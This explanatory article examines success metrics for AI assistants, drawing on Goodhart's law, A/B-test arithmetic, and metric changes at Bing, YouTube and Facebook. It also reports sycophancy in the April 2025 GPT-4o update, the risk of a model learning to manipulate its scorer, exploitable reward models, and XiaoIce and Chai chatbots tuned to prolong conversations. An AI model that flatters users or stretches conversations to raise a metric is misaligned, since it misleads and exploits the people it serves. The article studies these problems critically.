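# Choosing success metrics for AI assistants: engagement, ratings, retention, task completion and wellbeing

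## What is a success metric, and how does it change the way an assistant behaves?

A success metric is a number a company uses to judge whether its product is doing well. A company that runs an AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers requests in ordinary language) has five main options. It can measure engagement, which is how much people use the assistant, in minutes, messages, sessions or active days. It can collect users' ratings of the answers. It can also measure retention (how many users come back), task completion (how many requests end with the user getting what they came for) or wellbeing (how users' lives are going, as far as a survey can capture that). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) ranks task completion above time spent, but other rankings are possible.

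Staff use the success metric to train models and to decide which model to release and what to build around it. Over time, the metric affects how long the assistant's answers are, how warm they sound and how often they contradict the user.

### The numbers on the dashboard

A company usually tracks several metrics, and sooner or later two of them conflict. The north-star metric is the one it puts first when that happens. For example, if a company's north star for its tutoring chatbot is the share of students still active after three months, it will keep a change that raises this share even if students send fewer messages a day.

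That example uses retention, the share of users still active a given time after starting. If 1,000 people first open a chatbot in March and 300 of them are using it three months later, its three-month retention is 30%. A cruder metric, daily active users, is the number of people who use the product on a given day, whether they ask it one question or talk to it for five hours. Companies also publish weekly counts, and OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record highs for both daily and weekly users. The essay *AI metrics* calls the weekly figure weak, arguing that a tool people open once a week isn't changing their lives.

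A session is one continuous period of use, and where it ends is a matter of convention. In Google's web analytics, a session ends by default after 30 minutes without activity, according to Google's *[GA4] Session*, and the site's owner can extend that to almost eight hours. If someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe at six o'clock and returns at a quarter to seven because the soup is too salty, that counts as two sessions on the default setting but one on a one-hour setting.

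To find out whether a change affects any of these numbers, companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of the product and compare the results. For example, one group might get a chatbot that answers in a paragraph, and the other a chatbot that answers in a page. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe such tests as the standard way technology companies, including their own, Spotify, make product decisions.

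North-star metrics often respond too weakly for an ordinary A/B test to settle anything, a problem that *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) treats as common across the industry. The arithmetic explains why. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from Netflix, gives the usual formula for the number of users that each version needs:

n = (z + 0.84)² × 2ω / τ²

Here τ is the effect the company hopes to detect and ω is the variance of the outcome across users. The significance threshold, z, is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a chatbot with 30% retention, ω is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Detecting a one-percentage-point increase in retention needs about 26,000 users per version, and detecting a 0.2-point increase needs about 650,000. If the metric is three-month retention, the company also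 has to wait three months for the result.

So companies use proxies, which are measurable substitutes for things they can't measure, or can't measure in time. Messages sent in the first week can stand in for retention, and a thumbs-up can stand in for having been helped. The company will eventually learn each user's actual retention and can check the first proxy against it. But logs don't record whether a user was helped, so an error in the second proxy can go unnoticed for years.

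Companies also set guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while the company tries to improve another metric. Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of a Spotify test that aims to raise minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, so that music doesn't gain simply by replacing podcasts. The team has to show that the guardrail has not fallen by more than a margin fixed in advance. A chatbot company testing shorter answers might aim for more completed tasks, with the share of answers containing a factual error as its guardrail.

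### From the dashboard to the answer

A success metric changes how a chatbot behaves only when people act on it, whether in training the model, choosing which model to launch, or designing the product around it.

In training, the metric becomes a reward, usually through a reward model, a second model that scores responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the common method, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the reward model to predict which answer a person will prefer. If the people comparing answers favour replies to a worried patient that open with sympathy, the reward model will learn to score sympathetic openings highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the assistant writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update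 makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each signal affects how the assistant behaves. Product data can also be used directly as a reward signal, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy (agreeing with or praising users beyond what the facts justify).

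A company can also use the metric to choose which candidate model to launch. OpenAI says it gives a promising candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. A candidate that draws more messages can win the test even if no one trained it to do so.

A company can also change the product around a model without changing the model itself. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the company places before every conversation, and adding a line that asks the assistant to end with a follow-up question can change millions of conversations the same day. The metric also affects which features a company adds. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions, which a team whose target was minutes of use would have had trouble justifying. The metric affects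 pricing too, because a company has a reason to give its best model away if it counts weekly users, but to charge for it if it counts revenue per user.

### Choosing is a form of pressure

A metric can change an assistant's behavior for the worse even if it is never used in training. Suppose a company has ten candidate models that are equally useful but differ in how much they praise the user, and it launches the one that gets the most thumbs-up. If users give more thumbs-up to models that praise them, the winner will probably be one of the more flattering candidates. Developers then build the next ten candidates from that model, so the next choice starts from a more flattering base.

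*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the simplest way a metric can create selection pressure, in which a decision-maker keeps every option that scores above some threshold and discards the rest.

Gao and colleagues analyse best-of-n sampling, a version that operates on single answers. The assistant drafts n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward-model score. This changes which answers reach users without changing the assistant's weights. The shift is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Picking the best of ten gives 1.4 nats, and picking the best of a thousand gives 5.9. The pressure towards high-scoring answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

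### Goodhart's law

A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart put the idea forward in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest past relationship with incomes and inflation. Those relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart commented that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. A first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes this as a humorous, throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the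 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. In the extremal kind, selection leads to cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the data that trained the reward model, it will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra words help.

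The causal kind arises when someone intervenes on the metric, or on something linked to it, and so breaks its connection with the goal. People who find a chatbot useful open it often, but a daily notification that makes them open it more often does not make it more useful. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. A product team whose bonus depends on ratings might show the rating buttons only after answers likely to please. The second party can also be the model, if it learns to manipulate whatever scores it.

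The regressional kind is unavoidable wherever a proxy is inexact, and it is simple enough to calculate. Write P for a candidate's score on the proxy, V for its real value to users and E for the error, so that P = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, with zero standing for the average candidate. The best guess of V from P is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P. Because E is independent of V, that covariance is just Var(V), and the variance of P is Var(V) + Var(E). Hence:

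expected V given P = P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If value and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a candidate that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is probably only 5 points better for users. If the error varies three times as much as the value, the expected gain is 2.5 points. If the error varies a quarter as much, the expected gain is 8 points.

The same model can estimate how much of the winner's score is error in the launch decision. Suppose V and E each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the company picks the top scorer of ten candidates. On average, the winner will score about 11 points above the mean, and about 5.4 of those points will be error. Some of that error is luck, which disappears when the company repeats the test, but any error from a habit of flattery will remain.

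On these assumptions the top scorer is still the right one to launch. As Gao and colleagues point out, expected value keeps rising with the proxy if this is the only kind of Goodhart effect, though the company gains less than its dashboard suggests. Whether this holds depends on how the errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, confirm that the goal keeps improving when the errors are normal, although the proxy is almost no help in picking the best of the very highest scorers. They then construct a case with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a normal curve allows, in which the largest errors tend to fall where real value is lowest. In that case, raising the proxy pushes expected value towards its minimum. A chatbot would fit that case if its highest-rated answers were the ones telling people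 that a ruinous plan was brilliant. A company can't easily tell which case it is in, because it observes only the sum of the value and the error.

### Feeds select, assistants write

Much of what companies know about optimising for a metric comes from social media feeds, which rank posts that already exist. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes how platforms pick the items each user is predicted to click on, reply to or share, because this keeps people coming back. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms want this because session length, engagement and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers. The metric determines which post comes first, and it affects what posts say only indirectly, as people learn what does well and write more of it.

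An assistant composes each reply instead of selecting from a stock of existing posts, so a metric used in its training affects the writing itself, including its length, its warmth, whether it corrects a mistaken premise, and whether it ends on a question that invites another message. If flattery raises the metric, a feed can only show flattering posts that already exist, and few of them will be about a particular user's business plan, whereas an assistant can write one on request. This also makes the extremal kind of failure easier to reach, because the supply of existing posts no longer limits how far a trait can go.

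Usage logs are also hard to interpret. *AI metrics* considers a user who asks a chatbot one question and doesn't try again. The answer may have been right, the user may have believed a wrong answer, or the user may have given up and gone to Google. Each of the five candidate metrics has some similar gap. The times in the table are rough and assume a product with enough users for a test.

| Candidate metric | What the company counts | How long a result takes | Main blind spot |
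|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Minutes, messages, sessions or active days | Hours to days | A long conversation may mean interest, or an assistant that needed ten attempts |
| User ratings | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or choices between two answers | Seconds for one rating, days for enough of them | A pleasing answer and a helpful one can earn the same click |
| Retention | Share of users still active a set time after starting | Weeks to months | People also return out of habit, or for want of an alternative |
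| Task completion | Share of requests in which the user got what they came for | Minutes if the outcome shows in the chat, days or longer if it happens elsewhere | Silence after an answer may mean success, an unnoticed error or a user who gave up |
| Wellbeing | Stand-ins for how a person's life is going, such as a loneliness score or later regret about time spent | Weeks to months | Most of what moves these scores has nothing to do with the assistant |

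## What happened when search, video and social media companies changed what they counted?

Search, video and social media companies ran into many of these blind spots years before chatbots became popular. Bing, YouTube and Facebook each moved away from a misleading metric, then found gaps in its replacement. Bing's engineers published their own analysis, but YouTube's history comes from company posts and reporters' sources, and most of what outsiders know about Facebook comes from leaked documents.

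### Bing: from queries to sessions

Microsoft's executives judged the search engine Bing by two long-term goals, its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results, Bing appeared to be doing better. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

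People who couldn't find what they wanted on Bing searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant compared with the results. A team that treated these increases as improvements would have made Bing worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

To find a better metric, the engineers split the total into three parts:

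distinct queries per month = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

Bing used the common 30-minute cut-off for sessions. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two terms can tell the team anything. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back with new questions. Queries per session should fall, provided people still finish what they came to do, because a good search engine gets them there in fewer attempts. Some invented figures show how the total can mislead:

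| Version | Sessions per user per month | Queries per session | Queries per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Worse results | 9.6 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| Better results | 10.4 | 1.8 | 18.7 |

On the last column alone, the worse results score 10% higher and the better results score 6% lower. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the score that decides which changes to launch. Revenue stayed in that score, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu say in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on A/B tests, that Bing weighs it against measures of user experience. They warn that using revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its site with ads.

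The new metrics can mislead too, though Bing's engineers describe nothing as dramatic as the bug. They would have preferred to count tasks, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Someone who gives up on a search at lunchtime and tries again in the evening adds a session, which looks like satisfaction. Queries per session can fall because people found the answer on the first try or because they gave up after it.

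Search companies had generally treated a search with no click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), a Google paper by Li, Huffman and Tokuda, showed why that can be wrong. It defines good abandonment as a search in which the results page itself meets the user's need, so they have no reason to click or search again. For example, someone types "weather Leeds" and reads the forecast at the top of the page. The study covered computers and phones in three locales and found that potentially good cases made up a significant portion of all abandoned searches. The rate was higher on phones in every locale.

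The problem grew as search engines began to display answers directly. A company that counts clicks as success will score its search engine lower when users find the answer without clicking. Leaving satisfied without a click is called good abandonment, and Khabsa, Crook and colleagues still call predicting it a hard problem in the Microsoft paper *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016).

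### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

Before 2012, YouTube tuned its search results and suggestions to produce views. Its post from that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, acknowledges that this favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that held people's attention. YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one promising video after another, only to find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counted as a view even though the fan hadn't found the highlights, much as failed searches added to Bing's query count.

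In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the minutes people spend watching. Views immediately dropped by 20%, while total viewing time rose. The company favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions overall, not only videos that people would finish, and reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they found. It also pointed out that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had plenty of room to grow. Some video makers had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that the tactic might backfire.

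Susan Wojcicki, who took over YouTube in 2014, embraced a target of a billion hours of watch time a day and later said it gave the technical staff "a North Star", according to Bergen in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*. YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Viewing had grown more than sevenfold since 2012, when it was 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day.

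According to Bloomberg's summary of the same investigation, executives focused so much on viewing time that they were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings about extreme and misleading videos. YouTube disputes part of this, saying it has seen no evidence that borderline videos (those that come close to breaking its rules) are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views each than videos saying the Earth is round. Neither side has published an experiment that isolates the effect of the watch-time target, so it's hard to say how much of the problem the target caused.

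YouTube's next metric was "valued watchtime". The company asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time only if they give it four or five. An hour of random late-night videos that a viewer would give three stars adds 60 minutes to watch time and nothing to valued watchtime. A 20-minute language lesson with five stars adds 20 minutes to both. Most people never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and checks its predictions against survey answers held back from training.

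Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube's recommendation system shifted toward satisfaction in 2016. They also report that YouTube was using another internal metric, "quality watch time", before it had decided what "quality" meant.

Measured satisfaction depended on who responded. Fans tend to rate their favourite stars highly whatever the video contains. Bergen and Shaw cite Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Hostile viewers can skew ratings the other way, as they did when they disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against its policies. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

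YouTube added judgements from people outside the audience. Trained evaluators rate how authoritative or misleading a video is, and models extend their ratings to the rest of the site. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. It says people in the US then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop shows that demotion reduces viewing of videos YouTube labels borderline, but it doesn't show how accurate the labels are.

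YouTube's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists the system's goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. The signals it lists include viewing time, likes, shares, survey answers and clicks on "not interested". The page doesn't give their weights, so an outsider can't tell how many minutes of viewing a bad survey answer outweighs.

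### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

Until January 2018, Facebook's News Feed product managers aimed to help people find relevant content. Professionally made video was spreading fast through the feed, while comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017 and people wrote fewer posts of their own.

Facebook adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described it as a shift towards connecting with people and away from "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly cited research suggesting that watching passively was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. Internal memos obtained by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) and reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* also record a fear that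 people would eventually stop using the site.

The best-known figure for lost time, roughly 50 million hours a day, predates the January change. Facebook (2018) reported this cut in its results for the last quarter of 2017, crediting changes that included showing fewer viral videos. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) puts the drop at about 5%, or roughly two minutes a day per daily user, while the number of daily users rose from 1.37 to 1.4 billion. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell again after the January change, but give no figure.

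Facebook measured interactions by giving each kind a number of points. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Leaving the multipliers aside, suppose a photo of a new baby gets 200 likes and 5 substantial comments, for a total of 350 points. A post mocking the drivers of a nearby town gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 substantial comments from people arguing, for a total of 1,120 points.

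In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the effects of its new ranking. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook classed every comment as significant, together they counted as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers were finding similar problems. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In a survey by data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

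By other measures the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meant more to users. Facebook's public reason for the change was wellbeing, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those on the new ranking and a group kept off the recent changes for six months.

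The five points for an angry reaction later became notorious. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The weight could make a big difference to posts that drew many angry reactions, but the 30 points for comments and reshares probably mattered more overall. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry clicks a week against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, the angry clicks would amount to about 3% of the points from likes.

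Facebook corrected the formula in stages. It cut every emoji reaction to four points in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting one-character comments, each worth 15 likes, which people had been posting to push items up the feed. It reduced the boost for civic and health posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. In August 2021 it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

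The way Facebook demoted bad posts was also flawed. The average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no cap, and a few reached as high as a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

Hagey and Horwitz's documents help explain why the corrections took so long. Facebook had introduced the MSI metric to make the site healthier, but it became a reason to turn down a safety change. In April 2020, staff proposed removing the reshare boost more widely. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to the manager who briefed him, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

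These documents came from a leak, and reporters chose which ones to quote. The political parties were describing their own motives, and Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. About 14 months after the algorithm changed, Nieman Lab reported that angry reactions dominated many pages, but it also said that such content might have risen without the algorithm. The change to the angry reaction is stronger evidence. After Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that activity on the site was unaffected.

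Courts have since taken up the argument. In March 2026, a jury found Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. In August, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified in another case that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

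### Do people want what an engagement ranking shows them?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

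The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of spread. On a normal curve, a shift of 0.47 moves the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and a shift of 0.06 moves it to the 52nd.

| What readers reported | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
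| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking selected strongly for anger and only slightly for what people said they wanted. For political tweets, it was worse at giving people what they said they wanted than showing the newest tweets first. Yet Twitter's own experiments show that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Twitter's time-spent figures measure only what people choose in the moment, and economists have models of how such choices conflict with what people endorse on reflection.

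Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that each person had most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

This second result is more tentative than the first. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets they could choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets, while experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on how people felt about the other political side.

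### What platforms learned from other signals

Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people for a day, including staff from seven large platforms, to agree on what their companies had learned about ranking. Several of the paper's authors work for such platforms, and much of the evidence is private. The paper uses "retention" broadly, to include daily active users and number of sessions.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a site longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, average time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But a chronological feed can also show people more content from untrustworthy sources. In the same experiment, the share of views going to such sources rose by 70% on Facebook, whose normal ranking used quality scores as well as engagement.

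Those quality scores are ratings of a post or video that don't depend on who is looking at it. Participants generally believed that many of them raise retention in the long run, even if they reduce engagement at first. Facebook kept one random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month, that group was viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years its members were less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, so in both cases an ordinary test would have favoured the version that did worse in the long run.

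Surveys about individual posts were the other signal that participants liked, and five of the seven platforms already used them. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms had found that their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but the paper's authors knew of no clear public evidence for this.

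Few people use settings to say what they want. When Facebook's parent company made hiding like counts optional, 0.72% of people chose it, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Even large changes to ranking typically moved broader survey measures, such as wellbeing or polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Under the usual sample-size formula, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 completed surveys in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 requires about 157,000.

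### Which lessons carry over to an assistant?

Bing's experience applies most directly to AI assistants, because people usually come to a chatbot, as they do to a search engine, to get something done. If 100 people ask for a spreadsheet formula and the first answer works for all of them, they send 100 messages in total. If half of them need three more attempts, they send 250, so measured engagement is much higher even though the assistant did worse. Good abandonment should also be more common with an assistant than with a search engine, since the answer is in the chat and there is often nothing to click.

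The reversals that Facebook and YouTube saw in longer tests could plausibly happen with AI assistants too. They seem possible without a feed, as long as people enjoy something at first and later tire of it, as they might with constant praise. But Cunningham and colleagues have no data on chatbots, and Facebook's reversal took somewhere between a month and two years to appear, so an AI company has little idea how long to run its own tests.

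YouTube's flat-earth problem is probably harder for an assistant. Users can be satisfied with false information, so someone else has to judge accuracy. YouTube can apply one rating to millions of views of a video, but an assistant writes a new reply each time, so other models have to do most of the judging. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected generative AI to make such ratings cheaper but did not settle how much people would still need to be involved.

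The Twitter study's alternative feed points to a risk in relying on ratings. People asked for fewer tweets from their opponents, and they might likewise rate an assistant higher if it takes their side.

The outrage on Facebook mostly depended on an audience. An angry post earned points because strangers argued under it and reshared it, which can't happen in a private chat. Bing's jump in revenue depended on ads beside the results. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions earns nothing extra when a bad answer leads to five more messages, and it has to pay for the computing. If the chatbot showed ads, those extra messages would bring in revenue.

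An assistant has no direct counterpart to video makers and publishers, but training can adapt its replies to a metric as they adapted their work. Publishers took months to work out what a 30-point comment was worth, and some disliked what they were making as a result. If an AI company rewards its model for the number of messages users send, each training update favours replies that bring more of them. Peretti and the Polish parties told Facebook what its formula was doing to their work. An AI company gets no such complaints from its model, so it has to look for the change in the replies.

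## What happens when an assistant is tuned to keep people talking?

Microsoft, Chai Research and Meta have tuned chatbots to hold people's attention and published the results. These were social chatbots, used for company or entertainment, so the numbers don't transfer directly to an assistant that drafts emails. They do show how readily tuning can make a chatbot more engaging.

### What a long session can mean

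One person might spend 50 minutes with a chatbot, absorbed in a detective story they are making up together. A student might spend 50 minutes on a difficult proof and understand it by the end. A third person might spend 50 minutes asking for a table with its columns in the right order and never get it. The dashboard records 50 minutes for each of them, and their message counts may match too.

Comparing conversation length with users' ratings helps only a little. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) compared the two for a bot built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational bots. Ratings rose with the number of turns but eventually dropped off, possibly because the bot ran out of new things to say. An earlier analysis of all the Alexa Prize bots had found that longer conversations got better ratings. So satisfaction may rise with length over the usual range but not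 in very long chats, which are what a company encourages when it optimises for length.

### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion designed to form lasting emotional bonds with people. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports 660 million users in five countries. XiaoIce's success metric was conversation turns per session, and it averaged 23, compared with 14.6 for the best Alexa Prize systems of the time.

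Zhou and colleagues knew that the metric could mislead. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can add turns, while a skill that quickly books a ticket reduces them. They therefore averaged the metric over one to six months and counted active users, reasoning that few people would return to a dull bot. This approach accounts for dull replies, but it doesn't identify people who return often and wish they didn't.

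In one of the paper's example conversations, a woman tells XiaoIce that she is exhausted from waiting for a late train, and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and they go on for about 30 more turns, partly about her love life. Zhou and colleagues present this as empathy that helped her regain her confidence after a break-up. They may be right, but the turn count would be the same if she had only lost half an hour's sleep.

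The longest text conversation reported in the paper lasted 29 and a half hours and ran to 7,151 turns, or about four a minute. The paper warns that users might become addicted. To protect users' health, Microsoft set a 30-minute timeout that forced them to take breaks, in effect limiting its own main success metric.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, went further and trained a reward model on users' behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled replies without paid annotators. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as unengaging if it came in the last message or two before the conversation ended. The reward model learned to predict those labels from up to 24 million examples. In live use, Chai generated four drafts of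 each reply and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

Choosing from four drafts shifts the distribution of replies by only about 0.6 nats, by the earlier formula. Even so, one such reward model lengthened conversations by 51%, and the largest increase was 70%. Conversations also became 3% shorter when Chai added a one-second delay to each reply, so a faster server can lengthen conversations without improving the replies.

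Chai also ran a 30-day test of three reward models, each trained to predict something different. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first model produced the longest conversations but increased retention the least. The second barely lengthened conversations but increased retention twice as much. The stated margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points either way, so the two ranges don't overlap. If Chai had chosen by conversation length alone, it would have launched the model with the smallest retention gain.

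Irvine and colleagues planned a "data fly-wheel", in which they would use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Meta was running something similar by 2024, and it lists XiaoIce among the predecessors of its own system.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, the first seven of which came before the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase two metrics:

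breadth = average, over all users in the test group, of the share of days on which each user engaged

depth = total activity in the test group ÷ number of users with any activity

The paper defines activity only as an aggregate measure of engagement, such as total messages sent. Suppose four users send 40, 10, 2 and 0 messages in a week, on 5, 2, 1 and 0 days. Breadth is 8 active days out of a possible 28, or 29%, and depth is 52 messages ÷ 3 active users, or about 17. If a new version puts off the third user, who stops opening the app, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 50 ÷ 2, or 25. Because depth can rise when a casual user leaves, it is safe to interpret only alongside breadth.

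Each development cycle starts with logged conversations from the current version. Filters remove unsafe or identifying material, and a sampling step thins out near-duplicates. Annotators then read a character's description and a conversation, compare two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. Their choices train the main reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would choose reply A over reply B is:

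P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Smaller models predict what users will do, such as whether they will write again within ten minutes. The team found these models too easy to exploit to use as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and Meta used two of them only to help choose training examples. Not all of them favour longer chats, since training on emoji reactions has made a model end chats sooner.

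The chatbot then trains on the best-scoring replies to real prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it further to score highly. Candidate versions that pass offline checks go into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Conversations with the new version supply data for the next cycle.

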